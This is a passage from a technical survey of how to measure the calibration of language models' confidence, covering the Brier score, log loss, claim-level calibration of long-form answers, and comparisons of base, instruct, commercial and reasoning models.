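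Neither method accounts for mistakes by the grader or the equivalence judge. If a grader always rejects a certain kind of correct answer, the bootstrap repeats that mistake in every resampled set, and the interval can be narrow yet exclude the true calibration error.

### The Brier score and ranking measures

As the first section showed, a model that gives all hundred answers a confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of zero, but its confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. We need a second measure to detect this.

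The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score separates exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{squared RMS error} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a),$$

where $a$ is overall accuracy and resolution measures how widely the accuracy of the bins varies. For the hundred questions, this gives 0.018 − 0.012 + 0.2275 = 0.2335.

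The AUROC from the previous section measures only how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting as half. The three measures can disagree about the same hundred answers:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.234 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.62 |

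The constant confidence has a better Brier score than the original confidences, because their miscalibration raises the score more than their resolution lowers it. The last row replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. This removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the last row has the best Brier score and the same AUROC as the first row. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration. For example, dividing every confidence by ten would leave it at 0.62.

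Another ranking measure is the accuracy of only the most confident answers. With the original confidences, it is 75% for the top 40 answers, 70% for the top 80 and 65% for all 100. This is often the most useful measure for someone who plans to check the least confident answers by hand.

The Brier score depends heavily on accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475, far better than any row of the table, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. When models differ in accuracy, it helps to compare calibration error and resolution separately. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a similar point about plots. Two methods of correcting confidences were much harder to compare in its SmoothECE diagrams, which don't show how informative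 the confidences are.

### Why the log loss breaks down

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The log loss is another, defined as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer. Band and colleagues based their training reward on the log loss, but it fails as an evaluation measure for free text.

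If a response doesn't mention the correct answer, their reader gives that answer a probability of zero. The loss is then infinite, and one such question among 10,000 makes the average infinite too. Sampling has the same problem when none of the sampled responses contains the correct answer, which is common on hard questions.

Software often avoids the infinity by replacing zero with a tiny number, but the loss then depends on the number chosen. A floor of 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of 13.8 for each missing answer, and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ gives 34.5. If 5% of the correct answers are missing, they add 0.69 to the average loss with the first floor and 1.73 with the second. A model that always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69.

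The log loss is infinite for any wrong answer with a confidence of 1, even when it is applied only to the confidence in the top answer. Sampled confidences reach 1 whenever all the responses agree. The Brier score gives such a wrong answer a penalty of 1, the largest possible.

### Settings to report

Another researcher can compare a calibration error with their own only if the report states:

- the number of questions, and how many had no usable answer or confidence;
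- the source of the confidence, with the prompt for stated confidences, or the temperature, the number of responses and the estimator for sampled ones;
- the models and prompts for reading, extraction, grouping and grading, with any measured error rates;
- the measure (ECE, RMS error or SmoothECE) and whether it includes a correction for chance;
- the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and the rules for edges and ties, or the kernel width for SmoothECE;
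- the interval, the number of resamples and the unit drawn, such as questions or documents;
- accuracy, average confidence, and a measure of how informative the confidences are, such as resolution or the AUROC.

Publishing a file with the confidence and correctness label for every question is even better. The file is small, and anyone can use it to recompute the error with different bins or a different measure without querying the model again. If it also includes the responses, others can check the extraction, grouping and grading.

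## Responses with many claims or partly correct answers

The methods described so far need one top answer per question and a verdict of right or wrong. A biography doesn't fit, because it may contain twenty claims of which twelve are true. An explanation or summary can also be good or poor without being simply right or wrong. Researchers either split such text into claims and grade each one, or give the whole response a score between 0 and 1.

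### Splitting a text into claims

Band and colleagues tested claim-level calibration on biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia articles, a task on which they hadn't trained their models. They adapted FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring factual accuracy:

1. Claude 2 splits each biography into separate claims.
2. It removes subjective claims, for example that someone had a profound impact on a sport.
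3. It checks each remaining claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia.
4. It assigns each claim a confidence. If the text gives a percentage, it copies that, and otherwise it interprets the wording.
5. Code pools the claims from all the biographies and computes one accuracy and one ECE.

For the fourth step, the prompt included a table of probabilities from a 1990 study of how people understand such phrases:

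| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0.05 |
| Doubtful, improbable | 0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 |
| Possible | 0.30 |
| Toss-up | 0.50 |
| Good chance | 0.65 |
| Likely, probable | 0.75 |
| Almost certain | 0.95 |

A fixed table makes the readings more consistent, but this one doesn't include "I believe" or "I think", so Claude 2 had to assign them values by analogy.

Splitting an answer into claims can also misrepresent the model's confidence. In one biography, the model gives 75% confidence that the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. A splitter may turn this into two claims, one for each team. If the 75% was for both being true, the model's confidence in each claim should be at least 75%, so copying 0.75 to both may understate it.

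Here are the results for the two Llama 2 models described earlier and for GPT-4. The last column shows 1 − accuracy, the ECE of an equally accurate model that never expresses doubt:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE without any doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual Llama 2 7B | 39.9% | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Calibrated Llama 2 7B | 46.8% | 0.266 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, told to give probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 | 0.241 |

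The calibrated model's ECE is 0.335 lower than the factual model's. Higher accuracy accounts for about 0.07 of this, and the expressions of doubt account for the other 0.27. The training therefore carried over to a new task. However, the calibrated model's ECE of 0.266 is still high, and far above its 0.108 on trivia.

### What a pool of claims measures

Pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose a model writes 10 biographies of famous people with 40 claims each, and 40 biographies of obscure people with 5 claims each. For the famous people, its confidence is 0.9 and 90% of the claims are right. For the obscure people, its confidence is 0.8 and 30% are right. The pool contains 400 claims with no gap between confidence and accuracy and 200 with a gap of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.17. If we weight each claim by one over the number of claims in its biography, every biography counts equally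 and the ECE is 0.40. The second figure better describes what a user finds in a typical biography from this set.

A model can also improve its score by being vague. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than "he joined Ferrari in 1996", but both count as one claim. Suppose a model makes ten specific claims without expressing doubt, and four are right. Its ECE is 0.6. If it adds ten vague claims that are all true, accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and the ECE drops to 0.3, although the reader has learned almost nothing new. Band and colleagues think their calibrated models were more accurate than the factual one on biographies for a similar reason, since a larger share of the calibrated models' claims were less precise. Reporting the number of claims per response helps detect padding, but not vagueness. Evaluators can control for both by specifying which facts the response must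 include.

Claims in the same text are not independent. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing the complement of a DNA sequence, so the answers could be checked without a fallible fact-checker. When 15% of the earlier items in a response were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time.

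Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which matches items by position, so one skipped DNA letter shifts all the later ones. Task difficulty may also contribute, since hard tasks produce more errors both early and late. To test for a direct effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers on the DNA task and had them continue. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones made the next letter less likely to be right. Correcting wrong letters helped, but by a smaller amount.

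Because of this dependence, a pool of claims is worth fewer independent observations than it contains. If each response has $m$ claims, and the correlation in correctness between two claims from one response is $\rho$, then $N$ claims are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 biographies of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 claims are worth about 2,100. The 95% interval for an accuracy near 50% is then ±2.1 points, not ±1.0. A bootstrap that draws whole biographies takes this into account.

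Pooled results can also look good when the confidences don't separate correct claims from incorrect ones within any one text. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to every claim about famous people and 0.4 to every claim about obscure people, with equal numbers of each, and each value matches the accuracy of its group. The pooled ECE is zero and the pooled AUROC is 0.77. But within each biography all the confidences are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the reader can't tell which claims to check. Amit and colleagues computed both the pooled AUROC and the AUROC within single responses, and the latter was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models.

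### Estimating a claim's confidence from samples

Most long text contains no stated confidence for each claim, but we can estimate one by generating more responses to the same prompt and checking how many support the claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares two versions of this estimate. If $K_s$ responses support a claim, $K_c$ contradict it and the rest don't mention it, then

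$$c_{\text{all}} = \frac{K_s}{K}, \qquad c_{\text{mentioned}} = \frac{K_s}{K_s+K_c},$$

where $K$ is the total number of additional responses. Suppose 2 of 20 responses support a claim about someone's first job, and the other 18 don't mention it. The first formula gives a confidence of 0.1 and the second gives 1.0. Neither is obviously right, because a model may omit a fact either because it is unsure or because the fact is minor.

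The paper also has models rate each claim from 0 to 10. These are the ECEs for Llama 3 8B, a small instruct model from 2024, on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics:

| Source of confidence | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Share of responses that mention the fact | 0.374 | 0.126 |
| The model's own rating | 0.268 | 0.035 |

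Counting a claim's absence from other responses as lack of support worked much better on biographies, probably because invented details rarely recur. The model's own ratings were best on LongFact but poor on biographies, so a method that does well on one kind of text may not suit another.

Sampling also gives generic claims higher confidence, because statements such as "she is famous" recur in many responses. The paper suggests that this is why sampled confidence was lowest in the middle of a text, where specific details tend to be. When the models judged their own claims, by contrast, confidence fell steadily from beginning to end.

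Another main finding of the paper is that calibration error was generally higher for claims than for whole responses. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the ECE from the share of all responses was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for responses. Averaging alone can produce such a difference. Suppose a response has five claims with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.3, and three claims in each group are right. The average confidence is 0.6 and 60% of the claims are right, so the response shows no error, but confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 within each group. A low response-level error is therefore weak evidence that a reader can trust the confidence in any particular claim.

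A more direct solution is for the model to write a numerical confidence next to each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to do this, and trains calibration and factual accuracy separately because the two interfered when combined. With these numbers, evaluators would not need the phrase table or the extra samples, but they would still have to check the claims.

### Scores between right and wrong

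Splitting a response into claims works for checking facts, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear or whether a summary leaves out the main point. For such text, a grader can give a score, such as 0 to 5, which we rescale to 0 to 1. A confidence of 70% could then mean either a 70% chance that the response is entirely correct or certainty that it is 70% correct.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, resolve this by giving every possible score its own probability. Correctness is also a distribution, because graders may disagree about the same response. To obtain the model's distribution, they either have it grade its own response several times without a reference answer, or measure how similar the response is to each of several others. They use three metrics:

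- **ECE-M** is a calibration error for each score, averaged with weights equal to how often that score occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y=s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

- **Correlation** compares the average score that the model's distribution implies with the average score from the graders, over all the responses.
- **Selective F1** measures how well the confidences pick out good responses. We select a response if the model gives at least a chosen probability to its score being above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of the selected responses that are good, recall is the share of the good responses that we selected, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

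Take 100 responses with three possible scores, in two groups of 50:

| Score | First group: confidence | First group: actual share | Second group: confidence | Second group: actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second group is perfectly calibrated. In the first, the gap is 0.2 for both a score of 0.5 and a score of 1. Over both groups, ECE(0) is zero, and ECE(0.5) and ECE(1) are both 0.1. Scores of 0.5 and 1 each occur 40% of the time, so the ECE-M is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. The correlation is 0.53. If we select responses with at least a 50% chance of a perfect score, we get the whole first group. This group has 50 responses and contains 30 of the 40 perfect ones, so precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

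ECE-M has a serious flaw in that it weights the gap at each score level by the share of responses with that score, so it ignores gaps at scores no response received. Suppose a model always predicts a score of 0 on a six-point scale, but the real scores are spread evenly over the five higher levels. The gap at 0 is 1, the largest possible, but its weight is zero. Each of the other levels has a gap of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, so the ECE-M is only 0.20. This happened in the paper's own tests on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. A baseline that put most of its confidence on the lowest score had an ECE-M of 0.282, slightly better than the 0.290 for repeated self-grading, even though its correlation was 0.007 and its selective F1 was zero. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using all three metrics.

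The results cover five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and are now mainly of historical interest. Similarity between responses was a better source of confidence than self-grading for factual questions, with an ECE-M of 0.183 on ASQA. For news summaries it was far worse, at 0.645 compared with 0.152 for self-grading. Two good summaries of one article can include different details, so low similarity needn't mean low quality. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-3.5 had the worst ECE-M of the five on ASQA but the best selective F1, which depends partly on how many good answers a model writes.

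### Similarity in place of equivalence

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, object that Huang and colleagues' metrics are hard to interpret because they leave open which similarity measure to use and how to combine the errors. Their alternative comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the highest expected benefit.

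They start from a similarity $S(y', y)$, which measures how useful the response $y'$ would be if the correct response were $y$. The samples represent the model's beliefs about the correct response. The best response $\hat{y}$ is the one with the highest average similarity to them, and that average, $u$, is the score the model expects to get. The model is calibrated if its responses get that score on average when we compare them with the reference $y_{\text{ref}}$:

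$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[S(\hat{y}, y_{\text{ref}}) \mid u] - u\,\bigr|.$$

If $S$ is 1 for equivalent answers and 0 otherwise, then $\hat{y}$ is the most probable answer, $u$ is its probability, and the formula becomes the usual ECE.

This method needs no answer classes, so it avoids the contradictory verdicts that can make grouping depend on the order of the samples. In the earlier example, four of the ten responses were "Seattle", two were "the Seattle area" and four were "Tacoma". If "the Seattle area" has a similarity of 0.5 to each city, and the two cities have a similarity of 0 to each other, then "Seattle" and "Tacoma" each have an expected score of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, while "the Seattle area" has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The vague answer therefore scores highest. Whether that is sensible depends on whether half credit reflects what the answer is worth to the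 user, so the choice of $S$ matters as much as the choice of classes did.

The method also works when responses can't be graded as simply right or wrong. For translations from English into Kurdish and Tamil, Wang and Holmes used a similarity score based on shared character sequences. The average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For question answering, they scored single responses and used each response's average similarity to other samples as its confidence. This was usually better calibrated than asking the model whether its answer was right. However, GPT-4o-mini judged both the similarity between samples and the similarity to the reference, so some of its errors may have canceled out, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

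Using only an expected score also brings back the ambiguity that Huang and colleagues wanted to remove. A model has $u = 0.5$ whether it predicts that every answer will be half right or that half its answers will be entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. A user who needs an entirely correct answer would want to know which of these the model is predicting.

### The same fact in short and long answers

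Calibration measured on short questions may not hold in long text, even though using short questions would avoid much of the work of checking claims. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gives reasons for this doubt. The study tested 16 small open models on five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, asking the five questions once separately and once combined in a single request.

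For nearly every model, the long answer and the answer to a separate question were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. In most of the mismatches, the model got the fact right only when asked separately. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, though the later questions may also have been harder.

The grader probably caused some of the mismatches, since it disagreed with a human annotator on 8.0% of the short answers and 5.2% of the long ones. If these were independent grader errors, they would make about 12% of the pairs look mismatched even if none were.

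A simple calculation shows what such mismatches could do to calibration. Suppose a model is right on 45% of facts in short answers and 40% in long ones, and the verdicts match on 75%. A fact that is right in the short answer is then right in the long one 67% of the time, and a fact that is wrong in the short answer is right in the long one 18% of the time. If these rates are the same at every confidence level and the short answers are perfectly calibrated, we get:

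| Confidence from short answers | Accuracy in long answers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 23% |

The model would look badly overconfident on the facts it knows best. The real effect is probably smaller at 0.9, because facts a model knows well should carry over more reliably.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, also compare short and long answers, but look at whether models express doubt. Each long question lists the facts to include, such as a film's director and release date, so a model can't avoid the hard ones. The prompt tells models to express uncertainty about anything they are unsure of. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated a fact without doubt, it was right 86.7% of the time in short answers and 75.3% in long ones. If we treat those plain statements as having a confidence of 1, the calibration error is 0.133 for short answers and 0.247 for long ones. For nine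 of the ten models tested, facts stated without doubt were less likely to be right in long answers.

In both formats, all ten models expressed doubt on fewer than 10% of the facts they didn't know. Yang and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in five tries. A fact that a model gets right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as known, and doubt about it would then count as a mistake. The measure may therefore penalize some justified doubt, but this can't explain why the models so rarely expressed doubt about facts they got wrong all five times.

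Before applying confidences measured on short answers to claims in long text, evaluators should check that the short answers and the long text agree. For example, if most of a model's short answers give a person's birth year as 1944 but its biography of that person gives 1949, the confidence in 1944 does not apply to the biography's claim.

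## What the measurements show about language models

On short questions, some language models are close to calibrated and others are badly overconfident. The result depends on how developers trained the model, whether it reasons before answering, and whether its confidence is estimated from repeated samples or stated in its answer.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of sampled confidence on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer. The questions came from two mathematical datasets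 (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They defined confidence as the most common answer's share of 50 responses sampled at a temperature of 1, and measured calibration error with SmoothECE.

| Model and style | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Well calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base, step by step (mathematics only) | Underconfident |
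| Instruct, word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruct, step by step (mathematics only) | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Size made little difference to calibration among the base models that answered directly. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model can answer fewer questions, but its responses differ more when it can't answer one, which lowers its confidence. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size.

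For overconfident models, the ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is the ECE of a model that gives the same answer every time. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in these models. A more accurate model may therefore have a lower error only because it is more accurate.

### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Nobody trained the base models to be calibrated on whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the models' calibration to the log loss, which training on text minimizes.

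Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. We could scale down the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer so that they add up to 0.6, and scale up the probabilities of everything else so that their total rises from 0.3 to 0.4. On the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. On average, the loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023. If a model is miscalibrated, a simple change would improve its predictions, and training should already have made that change.

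In general, let $c$ be the confidence in the top answer, and let $y$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by $e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}$ and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $\tau$ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adjustment. The average loss then changes at the rate

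$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-y)\bigr].$$

If this isn't zero for some $\tau$, then $\tau$ or $-\tau$ lowers the loss. If it is zero for every $\tau$, choosing a $\tau$ that is nonzero only near $c = 0.7$ shows that accuracy there must be 70%, and the same argument works at every other confidence. So a model is calibrated for its top answer exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

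The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin any adjustment with its first token. Let $g$ be the probability that a response with a given beginning will end in the top answer. The adjusted probability of the next token $t$ is

$$p'(t \mid \text{beginning}) \;\propto\; p(t \mid \text{beginning})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g(\text{beginning} + t)\bigr].$$

In the earlier Hendrix example, the first token is "Tacoma" with probability 0.4, "Seattle" with 0.3, and "It's" with 0.3, and "It's" is always followed by "Seattle". To lower the total probability of answering Seattle from 0.6 to 0.5, the model has to change these three probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It can adjust "It's" correctly only if it can already predict that the sentence will end in Seattle, but it doesn't need to know whether Seattle is the right answer.

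This leads to the main prediction: a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own distribution over answers before it writes anything. That is plausible for the capital of France. It is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, because the reasoning determines the answer. Parts of the argument are still conjecture:

| Step | Status |
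|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence lowers the loss | Proved |
| If a model can predict its own answers as it writes, a small addition to it can represent the adjustments | Proved |
| Training can easily learn those adjustments | Conjectured |
| Training on text leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| Base models are therefore calibrated where they can predict their own answers | Conjectured, with experimental support |

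The argument also requires test questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model trained on human writing may give a popular false answer with high probability.

The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers, including those that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, are sometimes much worse calibrated than base language models. Developers of classifiers often continue training as long as accuracy improves, even after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and usually stop before it rises.

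### A test with small adapters

The theory can predict, without reference answers, which models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three response styles. They sampled 50 responses per question and reduced each to a short answer. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, to produce those short answers directly from the question. For step-by-step responses, the adapter had to predict the final answer without the reasoning.

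They measured the adapter's success on 2,000 other questions by the KL divergence between the model's distribution over answers $\pi$ and the adapter's prediction $q$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\ln\frac{\pi(k)}{q(k)}.$$

This is zero if the two match. If the model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the adapter predicts 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.31.

Among the 15 combinations of model and style, those with a low divergence also had a low calibration error. Divergence and calibration error were both high for the step-by-step responses and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The small model is the more informative case, because a simple rule that reasoning breaks calibration doesn't explain it. The evidence is limited because all 15 points come from one model family and one dataset. Most of the poorly calibrated points also come from step-by-step responses,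 which differ from direct answers in other ways, such as length and accuracy.

### What further training changes

The argument from the log loss doesn't apply to training with rewards. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, and their chances are 0.6 and 0.4. The log loss is lowest when the model gives them with those same probabilities. Now suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model gives the likelier answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

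$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model learns to give that answer every time, so its sampled confidence is 1 while its accuracy is 60%. Hu and colleagues also blame such right-or-wrong rewards for poorer calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of different kinds of training. The first was the base model. The second was also trained with the log loss to imitate example responses. The third had additional training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

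Nakkiran and colleagues blame "RL instruction-tuning" (RL is reinforcement learning) in their preprint abstract and "instruction-tuning procedures" in their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim than the later wording, because the version that only imitated examples was not badly miscalibrated. The comparison also covers only one model family.

*SupportCal* (2026) also found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions, in this case on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Both *SupportCal* and *BaseCal* (2026) use the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without reference answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the model with a reward that combines each response's correctness with its agreement with other samples. This training changes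 the distribution of responses that sampled confidence measures.

### Sampled and stated confidence in commercial models

Wang and colleagues compared sampled and stated confidence in five commercial models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and Mistral Large. The table shows the ECE for stated confidence and for held-out sampled confidence. To compute held-out sampled confidence, they picked the most common answer in one half of the responses and measured its share of the other half.

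| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 4,315 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,290 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,288 | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 4,169 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| | Mistral Large | 4,324 | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | GPT-5.4 | 2,128 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
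| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,486 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,111 | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 2,005 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| | Mistral Large | 2,128 | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 1,997 | 39.9% | 0.376 | 0.261 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 499 | 50.5% | 0.277 | 0.389 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,993 | 50.8% | 0.459 | 0.307 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 1,896 | 40.9% | 0.431 | 0.302 |
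| | Mistral Large | 2,000 | 38.9% | 0.472 | 0.474 |

Held-out confidence had the lowest error in 12 of the 15 pairs, and stated confidence in the other three. But no model was well calibrated by either measure, as even the lowest ECE in the table is 0.172.

Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA is the clearest exception. Its same-sample confidence averaged 0.835, but only 48.2% of its top answers were right. The difference of 0.353 equals its same-sample ECE, so it can't have been noticeably underconfident in any bin. It often repeated the same wrong answer. Its stated confidence was lower, averaging at most 0.482 + 0.203 = 0.685, because the ECE for stated confidence was 0.203 and ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

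GPT-5.4 shows the opposite pattern. It was less accurate on SimpleQA, but its same-sample ECE was only 0.198, so its sampled confidence averaged at most 0.534. Its answers varied much more, while its stated confidence was far too high. Stated and sampled confidence can differ like this because a model's answers don't necessarily follow the probabilities it reports. Hu and colleagues describe models that, when told a coin lands heads 70% of the time, can state that probability correctly but generate coin flips with different probabilities.

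Wang and colleagues argue that sampled confidence remains useful in the exceptions, because someone who relies on stated confidence alone has nothing to check it against and so can't detect miscalibration. This argument is weak for evaluation, because computing either ECE requires graded answers, and anyone who has those can check the stated confidence directly.

The count of 12 to 3 is also less firm than it looks:

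- On PopQA, stated confidence beat held-out confidence for Mistral Large by only 0.0013, which is effectively a tie.
- On *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude's same-sample ECE was 0.457, slightly above the 0.456 for stated confidence. With that estimator, sampled confidence would win 11 pairs and stated confidence four.
- The bootstrap that favored held-out over same-sample confidence in 11 of 15 pairs did not compare either of them with stated confidence.

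The stated confidence is an average over all 50 responses, including those that don't give the top answer. If 30 responses answer Seattle with 90% confidence and 20 answer Tacoma with 50%, the average is 74%, although every Seattle response states 90%. Responses that don't state a percentage are counted as 100%, which raises the average.

Comparisons between models are harder still because the question counts differ. The table includes only questions with usable grouping and grading results, and Claude has 499 of these on PopQA, while the others have about 2,000. If the missing questions are harder or easier than the rest, including them would change Claude's accuracy and ECE. On those 499 questions, the difference of 0.11 between its stated and held-out ECEs is probably too large to be due to chance.

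A large calibration error can be easy to correct on a single benchmark. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression, which uses validation questions to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy that never slopes downward, to the confidences of five models on SimpleQA. The ECE typically fell from 60–90% to a few percent. Even with a low ECE, the corrected confidences may not separate right answers from wrong ones, and the correction may fail on a different kind of question.

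### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with non-reasoning models built from the same four base models of about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a problem, assessed its own confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. This seems to conflict with the step-by-step results above.

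These are the results for three of the model families on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous search questions:

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
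| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, every reasoning model in the table had a lower ECE than its counterpart despite being less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. The reasoning models were still overconfident on that dataset, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

The count of 33 needs a correction, though. The paper's tables list identical figures, to three decimals, for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on every dataset. These are different models, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out six comparisons gives 27 of 30, which supports the same conclusion.

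To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought on TriviaQA and had the model state its confidence again:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
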